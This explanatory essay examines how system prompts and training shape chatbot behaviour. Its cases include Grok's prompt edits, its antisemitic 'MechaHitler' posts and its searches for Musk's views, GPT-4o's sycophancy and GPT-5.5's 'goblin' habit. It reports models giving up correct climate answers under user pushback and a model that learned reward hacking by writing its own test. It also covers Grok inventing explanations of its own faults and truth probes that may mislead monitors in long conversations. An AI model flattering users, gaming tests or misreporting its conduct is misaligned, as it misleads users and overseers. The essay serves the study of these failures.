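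Fading attention is probably not the whole explanation. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) examines models that break constraints they can still repeat on demand, so the models still have access to the constraints. The steering method in *DIAL* (2026) acts on every token the model writes and doesn't depend on a distant prompt, yet its effect also weakened over ten turns. Its developers had trained it only on single replies. When they added earlier conversation to half of the training requests, the effect weakened less, which suggests that a lack of training on long conversations was part of the cause.

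### True and false inside the model

Drift also shows up in a model's internal activity. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in that activity along which models move away from the assistant persona during long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines whether a model's representation of what is true also drifts.

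They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the network's activity as it processed the answer, and fitted a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier gives each answer a score φ along one direction in the activity, which they call "factuality". They then calculated

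margin = Σ [φ(right answer) − φ(wrong answer)]

over a set of questions. A positive margin means that the right answers look more factual. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the vacuum question, it contributes 5. If the scores become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, and the wrong answer now looks more factual.

In a first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers, and two examples followed. The announcement greatly weakened the classifier's separation between right and wrong answers to science questions it had not seen. After the examples, the margin turned negative. The correct answers had not changed, so the classifier's direction may have been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

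Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new classifier that also learned from opposite-day conversations, so that its direction separated true from false whether or not the model was reversing its answers. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly stable for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of each conversation. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

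The stable results on science questions are consistent with the earlier finding that Llama 3.3 70B could talk like Charles Darwin with little change in what it represented as true. A conversation seems able to change more of what a model represents as true than a role does, but mostly on the topic of the conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues say only that these results are "consistent with" a model playing a role suggested by the conversation. The results are not evidence that Gemma came to believe it was a god. Another possibility is that the direction stopped measuring truth on those questions. Either possibility is a problem for anyone who monitors a model this way, because a classifier that works in an empty conversation may mislead several turns later. The methods described earlier, which use a model's internal activity to decide when it should abstain, would also need testing in long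 conversations.

### Climate facts under pressure

University College London and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, studied users who insist that true answers are false, rather than users who ask for false answers, as in the opposite-day test. They released their report on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the study covered up to 33 models, nine sets of climate and environmental data and 13 languages.

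The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. In the pressure test, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with made-up evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). All 15 models gave way. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, writes that every model ended up adopting the user's error and confirming false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues, however, reports that only some models could be pushed that far.

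Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disputed the models' answers. A model that began at 90% would end at 55% to 59%, so all the models abandoned some correct answers but probably kept most of them. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any credentials or evidence. If the changed answers account for the whole fall, that first disagreement alone lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points.

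A plain objection contains almost no information about the climate, but it makes a retraction more likely, because in many written exchanges a person who is told they are wrong apologises and corrects themselves. Post-training can strengthen this tendency by rewarding agreement. Each retraction then becomes part of the conversation the model is continuing, as an example of the assistant giving in.

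*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked only a neutral "Are you sure?", and 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false. OpenAI's o3, which had the best results on single questions, replaced a right judgement with a wrong one in 18% of trials.

A developer can tell the model in a system prompt not to change a correct answer under pressure, but users who object are sometimes right. Unless the model could tell a good objection from a bad one, it would also defend its mistakes.

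## Grok, corrected through its system prompt

A company that dislikes its chatbot's answers can rewrite the system prompt and get different answers the same day. Elon Musk's company xAI did this repeatedly in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot that people on Musk's social network X can get a reply from by tagging it in a post. Musk promised a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot and complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". xAI tried to address both concerns in its edits, and three times it disowned something that had been added to the instructions.

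### Edits from February to July 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found that it had been instructed to ignore sources naming Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer blamed an employee for the instruction, and the company removed it, as Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

The next change was much more visible. According to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo, someone altered the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. One reply to a question about a pitcher's pay did not mention baseball, but said that South African courts had called the claim "imagined". In that reply, at least, the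 edit had more control over the topic than over what Grok said about it.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change (IT-Online quotes the promise). It also said that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without a review.

In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and associated Jewish surnames with extremism. It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and continued to edit the system prompt.

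The table combines press reports with extracts from xAI's public record of changes, which Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) reproduce in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a study of what users think about system prompts.

| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions |
|---|---|
| 14 May | An unauthorised line directs Grok to give a specific response on a political topic |
| 6 July | Assume media opinions are biased; don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated |
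| 7 July, 11 pm Pacific | Retired instructions return by mistake, including one to match the tone of a post |
| 9 July | xAI deletes the line about "politically incorrect" claims |
| 11 July | Don't blindly trust the mainstream media |
| 12 July | A new line again allows "politically incorrect" answers |
| 15 July | Base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI |

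The second date is uncertain by a day. Morrow and Eadicicco, in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, date the edit to Sunday 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025) that the programmer Lucas Hansen dated it to Monday 7 July. Hansen also thought the new wording was more aggressive than the May prompt, which had instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media.

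### What caused the posts of 8 July

xAI apologised late on 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation at length. An update to the surrounding code had brought back deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired, and they stayed active for 16 hours. That would put their end at 3 pm Pacific time on 8 July, or 6 pm Eastern, which is about when Czopek reports that Grok began disavowing its posts.

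xAI looked for the cause using ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another was an instruction to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. xAI concluded that together these lines made Grok prioritize earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

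This is a plausible account of how a prompt can go wrong. A model is already likely to continue an abusive thread with more abuse, and an instruction to match the thread's tone makes that more likely. Anyone who tested the same instructions on friendly posts would probably have seen friendly, natural replies and no sign of the problem.

However, outsiders could not check which lines were responsible. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Reporters had blamed the lines they could see, which dated from 6 July. Those lines and the retired ones were active at the same time, and xAI withdrew both within about a day of the posts, so outsiders can't tell from the public record what effect each had. xAI's decision to allow "politically incorrect" answers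 again on 12 July suggests that it did not consider that permission the main cause.

A second dispute is whether users caused the posts. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The historian Angus Johnston called this kind of explanation "easily falsified", as Ha reports in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (2025), and Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without user prompting. Tone-matching, which xAI mentioned, could explain replies in threads that were already hateful, but it explains hateful replies elsewhere less well.

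xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Several researchers disagreed, although the ones who spoke to Morrow and Eadicicco had no direct knowledge of xAI's methods. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, argued that a model can only talk about conspiracy theories if it has trained on them. Jesse Glass, who leads research at a company that trains language models, thought that Grok had seen a disproportionate amount of such material. The computer scientist Talia Ringer told reporters that a real fix would probably require retraining, and described filters and prompt edits as "Band-Aids" (Click2Houston's *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025)). Ringer suspected, though, that the posts came from an early release of Grok 4, which xAI's explanation does not support.

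Musk had given critics a reason to examine Grok's training. On 21 June, he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths. It is unknown whether xAI trained on any of them.

Both sides could be right. If the posts stopped when xAI removed the three lines, the lines were necessary for that behaviour. But they may not have been sufficient, because a model with different training, given the same lines, might have answered the same threads politely or refused. xAI could have tested this by giving the lines and threads to another company's model, but it mentions only tests of its own instructions in its statement.

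Grok's own explanations don't establish what caused its failures. After one of the July posts, Grok's output blamed "an earlier model iteration", while xAI later blamed the instructions rather than the model. In August 2026, Grok generated false accusations against Musk and a call for an assassination, then an explanation blaming a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to override its instructions, is a realistic danger for a chatbot that reads strangers' posts, but Grok generates explanations of its own faults the same way it generates any other answer.

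### A search that no instruction requested

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed a new problem. When someone asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his position in its reasoning. It did the same for abortion and US immigration, but not for the best type of mango. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that nothing in the system prompt told it to do this. The prompt in fact asked for sources representing all sides of a contentious topic.

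Grok's answer also depended on the wording of the question. When asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources and tables of arguments for and against.

xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, identified itself as a product of xAI, and looked up what the company or Musk had said. A similar search explained another embarrassment. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the July posts and answered "MechaHitler". Here the retrieved text supplied the error.

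On 13 July, xAI admitted in a note added to the prompt that taking views from its developers' public remarks was not the right policy for a truth-seeking AI, and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Until that fix was ready, xAI relied on the prompt. The line it added on 15 July begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". In another line, xAI instructs Grok not to trust third-party sources on the web or X about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for information on these subjects. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

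The second rule should prevent the surname error, but it also rules out accurate news reports about Grok's behaviour, because they are third-party sources. If a user asks what Grok posted on 8 July and Grok follows the rule, it has to answer from its weights, which may contain nothing about the episode.

### The New York Times test

In September 2025, The New York Times published a test of how the edits had affected Grok's political answers. Its reporters used Grok's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters preceded the questions with system prompts xAI had used on different dates, in effect recreating older versions of the chatbot.

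They asked the questions repeatedly, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, and analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). If there were five prompts and 2,000 responses, for example, each question would have about ten responses per prompt.

Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok was asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, and replied that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that, according to data, the left was associated with more violent incidents. Grok also said on 8 July that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and on 11 July that there were only two.

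By 11 July, more than half of the answers to the 41 questions had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times article quoted on FlowingData. At most about six answers stayed where they were.

These counts alone are weak evidence of an overall shift to the right. If each of the 35 changes were equally likely to go left or right, at least 21 would go right about 16% of the time. The division by subject is more informative, since random changes would be unlikely to move answers to economic questions one way and answers to social questions the other.

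According to heise online, the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers markedly to the left, and xAI reversed this within days. Meanwhile, the gap between Grok's economic and social answers had widened.

The Times test comes close to a controlled experiment on prompting, which would change only the prompt and keep the weights and questions fixed. The Times used the same questions each time and supplied the prompts itself. Old posts on X can't isolate the prompt's effect, because users ask different things, the surrounding threads differ, and xAI replaced the model on 9 July. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without the editorial instructions, whose answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If the reporters ran every prompt on the same model, the differences between versions must come from the prompts.

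xAI often changed several lines of the system prompt at once, so the test measures the effect of a whole prompt and can't show which phrase caused it. The prompts it used may also have been incomplete, and questions sent through an API leave out the hostile threads that xAI blamed for the worst posts.

The published results don't explain why an edit would move social answers in the opposite direction from economic ones. An instruction to distrust the media and think independently may give more influence to leanings from training. eWeek notes that most major chatbots lean left in political tests, which researchers attribute partly to training that rewards kind and fair responses. That might explain the change in social answers, but not the change in economic ones. An instruction such as "be politically incorrect" doesn't specify a position on each of 41 questions, so xAI could hardly have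 predicted every change from the wording.

A more direct correction could work as intended. After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his (New England Public Media (2025)). As with politeness, this change required no new knowledge.

The Times measured the political leaning of Grok's answers, not their accuracy. An answer that moves right may become more or less accurate, and many of these questions have no correct answer. The question about political violence does depend on evidence, but the answer also depends on how violence is measured. In June, Grok answered that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", a claim that The Decoder notes is supported by multiple studies. Its July answer counted incidents instead of deaths.

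xAI's prompt did include a safeguard for accuracy, since it allowed "politically incorrect" claims only if they were well substantiated. But like an instruction to say nothing false, that condition doesn't specify which claims qualify.

### What outsiders can learn from a published prompt

The published prompts let The Verge, a technology news site, report the new "politically incorrect" line on 7 July, the day before the worst posts. Readers could see that xAI had loosened Grok's instructions, but they could not have predicted from that one line that Grok would call itself "MechaHitler". Riedl told Morrow and Eadicicco that added words sometimes have very little effect and sometimes push a model "over a tipping point".

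*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) examines whether governments can regulate AI through its written instructions. A US executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both identify system prompts as something to govern. This approach assumes that reading the instructions reveals what the developer wants the system to do, and that writing a constraint makes the system obey it.

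Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about the second assumption. Some studies report that explicit values in a prompt reduce unsafe outputs, and that companies can adjust a model's behaviour this way without retraining it. Others report that models follow values from training more reliably than values that users write. One reviewed paper describes people who can read a prompt but not predict its effects as "essentially operating blind". Neumann and colleagues warn that regulating the text could give a "false sense of control".

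Grok's record gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. The published prompt history omitted a line that xAI blamed for the July posts, perhaps because xAI updated the public copy by hand. Willison suggested automating those updates. Grok 4 also consulted Musk's posts although it was prompted to find sources from all sides, so reading even the complete prompt would not have revealed this behavior. At the time, xAI had not published system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results.

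A published prompt is more useful for testing a model than for predicting its behavior. If the published text is complete and the company keeps the model available, anyone with access can run old and new versions of the prompt on the same questions, as the Times did. Reading the text can still reveal a developer's intentions, and the 109 users whom Neumann, Pi and Singh surveyed overwhelmingly wanted this openness.

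Developers could publish test results along with their system prompts, but Neumann, Pi and Singh found that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of how their prompts affect behaviour. xAI tested individual lines of Grok's prompt in July 2025, but only after the posts had appeared, and its apology included the conclusions without the data.

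## ChatGPT's trained habits and the instructions written against them

xAI blamed Grok's instructions for the posts of July 2025. OpenAI has twice had the opposite problem, a bad habit that came from training, and both times it wrote an instruction to restrain the habit while it worked on the model itself. Both habits concerned the model's style and not its facts.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please "sycophancy".

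By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) compared the two prompts. The old one included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI at first blamed the old system message. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

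OpenAI eventually attributed the sycophancy to a change in the rewards. In reinforcement learning, it combines several scores for each reply, including scores for correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

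A made-up example shows how an extra score can tip the balance. Suppose that the total reward is

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

where w is the weight on user feedback. An honest reply has a main score of 0.8 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering one has a main score of 0.6 and a 90% chance. With w = 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With w = 0.5, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The change happens at w = 1/3, and beyond that point training makes flattery more likely, although the main score still favours honesty.

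OpenAI did not catch this in its tests before the launch. Its standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the evaluation and user-test results and launched the update.

### How much the prompt could do about it

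A prompt against flattery lowers the odds of a flattering reply, but the result still depends on the odds that training set. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the updated model flatters in 30% of replies and the new prompt divides the odds by four. Flattery would fall to about 10% of replies. If the older model flattered in only 5% of replies, the same prompt would reduce that to about 1.3%. OpenAI published no measurement of its edit's effect.

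OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact" on a model's output than changes in post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

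The first comparison may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same kind of score. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. But according to the system card, OpenAI had adjusted the prompt of the GPT-4o that stayed in service. If that adjustment was still in place during the comparison, the retrained model did better than GPT-4o did with a corrective prompt.

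### Where the goblins came from

The second habit, which OpenAI traced in more detail, was overusing the words "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and included the two words at the request of a safety researcher who had seen them a few times. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

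The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT was "Nerdy", whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who must undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

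The Nerdy prompt invites whimsy, so it explains part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither word. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, it tended to score the replies with these words higher.

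OpenAI then tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. They became more common in both cases, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of samples mentioning goblins had risen from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. This would happen if training multiplied the odds of the word everywhere and the Nerdy prompt multiplied them again.

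OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. Under the Nerdy prompt, the reward favours playful replies.
2. Some of the replies with high scores contain a goblin.
3. Reinforcement learning makes such replies more likely, so goblins turn up more often in the replies that the model writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of the model's replies as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on these examples makes goblins more likely still.

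A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures had grown under the prompt for its Nerdy personality. After OpenAI retired that personality in mid-March 2026, goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. But the habit persisted in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option and used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

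### Why the reward did not stay under one prompt

OpenAI gave the reward only for replies written under the Nerdy prompt. But reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, which are the same under every prompt, so the change can also affect replies written without the Nerdy prompt.

Some habits do stay with their prompt, though. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the goblin case to study when this happens. They fine-tuned two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins. Each training run combined one model, one habit and one of 15 system prompts, which produced 120 trained models. They then measured how much more often each habit appeared under its training prompt than under other prompts.

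Their explanation is that a model has a default character, the assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that this character influences all the others. A habit trained under a prompt that brings out something close to the default should therefore spread widely. The results mostly fit this prediction. The further a prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

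After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the smaller model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. After training under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the mentions were largely confined to that prompt, where they were 61.9 percentage points more common than under others. So a reward under the Nerdy prompt might not have been enough by itself to spread the habit to other prompts.

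A further experiment suggests a possible cause of the difference. The table shows how often goblins appeared under prompts other than the one used in persona training, averaged over three personas.

| Goblin training | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|
| Under a persona only | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a persona | 68.0% |

Training under a persona alone hardly affected the model's other replies. Once goblins were part of the default character, the same training raised the share of other replies that mentioned goblins by more than 20 percentage points. This would fit the fourth step of OpenAI's loop. If OpenAI reused goblin-filled replies without the Nerdy prompt, they would have taught the model to mention goblins in its ordinary replies, and the effect of later Nerdy rewards could then have spread more easily. OpenAI does not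 specify how it stored those replies. The small models also learned by imitating answers that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only favoured such answers.

The experiments also suggest a possible remedy in training. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for changing how the model replies without a system prompt. In the smaller model, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high.

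### The ban on creatures

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them as a stopgap.

Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reproduces the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The rule appears twice in Codex's instructions, which are more than 3,500 words long.

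OpenAI also published a command for users who want to remove the instruction against mentioning goblins. It deletes every line containing the word "goblins" from the stored instructions for GPT-5.5 and starts Codex with the rest. The command does not change the weights, so the instruction had only masked the tendency. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, reports that Arena, a site that compares models, also saw the creature words in GPT-5.5's replies and noted that the site used no instruction against them.

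How well the ban worked is unknown, because OpenAI gave no rate of goblins with and without it. The LessWrong post reports a small test of five GPT models, with ten replies per question. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 named "goblin" eight times out of ten as its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". With the Codex prompt, it never did. When asked for a creature beginning with "G", however, GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times with the Codex prompt and never without it. (The question also told the model to ignore its system prompt.)

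GPT-5.5 produced no goblins in any of these tests, with or without the ban. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* cites this as evidence against a cause in training, but ten replies are too few to detect a rare habit. If a word appears in 1% of replies, ten replies will contain none of it about 90% of the time.

In the same test, GPT-5.5 was asked whether goblins are good or bad. It answered "Bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "Good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. The ban is only a small part of that prompt, so it may not have caused the change, but a reader of the instructions would not have predicted it.

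ChatGPT also kept mentioning goblins. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) lists examples from one long conversation about a presentation, including a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The published ban was for Codex, so these examples do not show that it failed. The writer responded to the goblins by adding a ban to their own ChatGPT instructions.

Better measurements exist for other trained habits. Zhao and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model to accept harmful requests. Separately, they trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems, where it learned to cheat by writing its own test. It did neither before training. The table shows how often it did each afterwards.

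| Trained habit | No system prompt | Prompt against the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting harmful requests | 100% | 26.2% |
| Cheating on coding problems | 41.8% | 53.6% |

The first instruction removed about three quarters of the behaviour. The second did not help, and the apparent increase could be chance, since results varied by several points between runs. The first may have worked better because the model could easily identify harmful requests, whereas "Do not resort to reward hacking" doesn't specify the trick it had learned. By that reasoning, the creature ban should work fairly well because it lists the words to avoid, while the instruction against flattery is vaguer.

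Both of OpenAI's instructions made sense as stopgaps. Its staff rewrote GPT-4o's prompt in a night, while a model trained against sycophancy did not reach users until August. A line in a prompt adds a few tokens to each request, and a developer can limit it to one product. It is also easy to reverse, as the goblin command shows. These advantages hold even if the prompt does not remove the habit completely. An occasional unwanted mention of a goblin does little harm, but a single false statement about a medicine could be harmful.

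### Twenty prompts, seen from inside the model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much different instructions change a model's internal activity. They gave 17 post-trained models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 100 questions under each of 20 system prompts and again with no prompt. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers compared each layer's activity with and without the prompt, using centred kernel alignment:

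CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of the activity without the prompt and Y is a table of the activity with it, both shifted so that each column averages zero. Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the activity has the same structure in both cases, apart from rotation and overall scale. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if the value fell below 0.95. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

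| Kind of prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Answer only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Subject | A doctor specialising in cardiology | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant" | 4.9% |

The order was the same in the larger models. In Llama 3.1 70B, personas changed 81.5% of the layers, while safety prompts changed 9.1%. A simple classifier could still tell in every layer which kind of prompt was present, with an average accuracy of 97.8% compared with 21% by chance, so the safety prompts did reach the network. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and that this helps explain why users can get around such instructions.

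The measurements support a narrower conclusion because the 100 questions covered general topics such as factual recall, reasoning and creative writing. A rule about refusing violent requests should have little effect on a model's answer to a harmless question. This would also explain why the prompt "You have no restrictions" affected the layers in almost the same pattern as the safety rules. Usama and Chang also cite earlier work showing that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activity, so a small internal change can be enough to affect whether a model refuses.

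In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the activity in the five most affected layers with activity from a run without the prompt changed the output more than doing the same in the five least affected layers. This is evidence that the changed layers matter, but the test used only coding requests and measured how much of the output was code.

None of the 20 prompts included an instruction to be accurate or to avoid a particular word, so the study can't show how deeply either kind of instruction affects a model. It does suggest why a few sentences describing a persona such as Nerdy change so much of a model's style.

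### What companies put in their prompts

Instructions about accuracy are a small part of the prompts that companies use. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies and other developers. Most were leaked or reconstructed, and only 31, all from Anthropic, were official. A program sorted the text by purpose and assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures, 12.4% to format and style, and 5.4% to safety. These shares are rough, because the program was right 73% of the time in a check of 48 passages.

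The researchers also counted 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". Of these, 639 were about tools, 468 about formatting and 229 about hallucination or accuracy. Among the lines about refusing or being unable to do something, only 20 mentioned uncertainty, although the program could not classify 1,998 others.

Many prompts may also give a model conflicting instructions. Patsakis and colleagues found language asking for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 prompts, and 85 contained instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. Some of these paired instructions may apply to different situations. The researchers studied only the text of the prompts, not whether differences between them change how the models behave.
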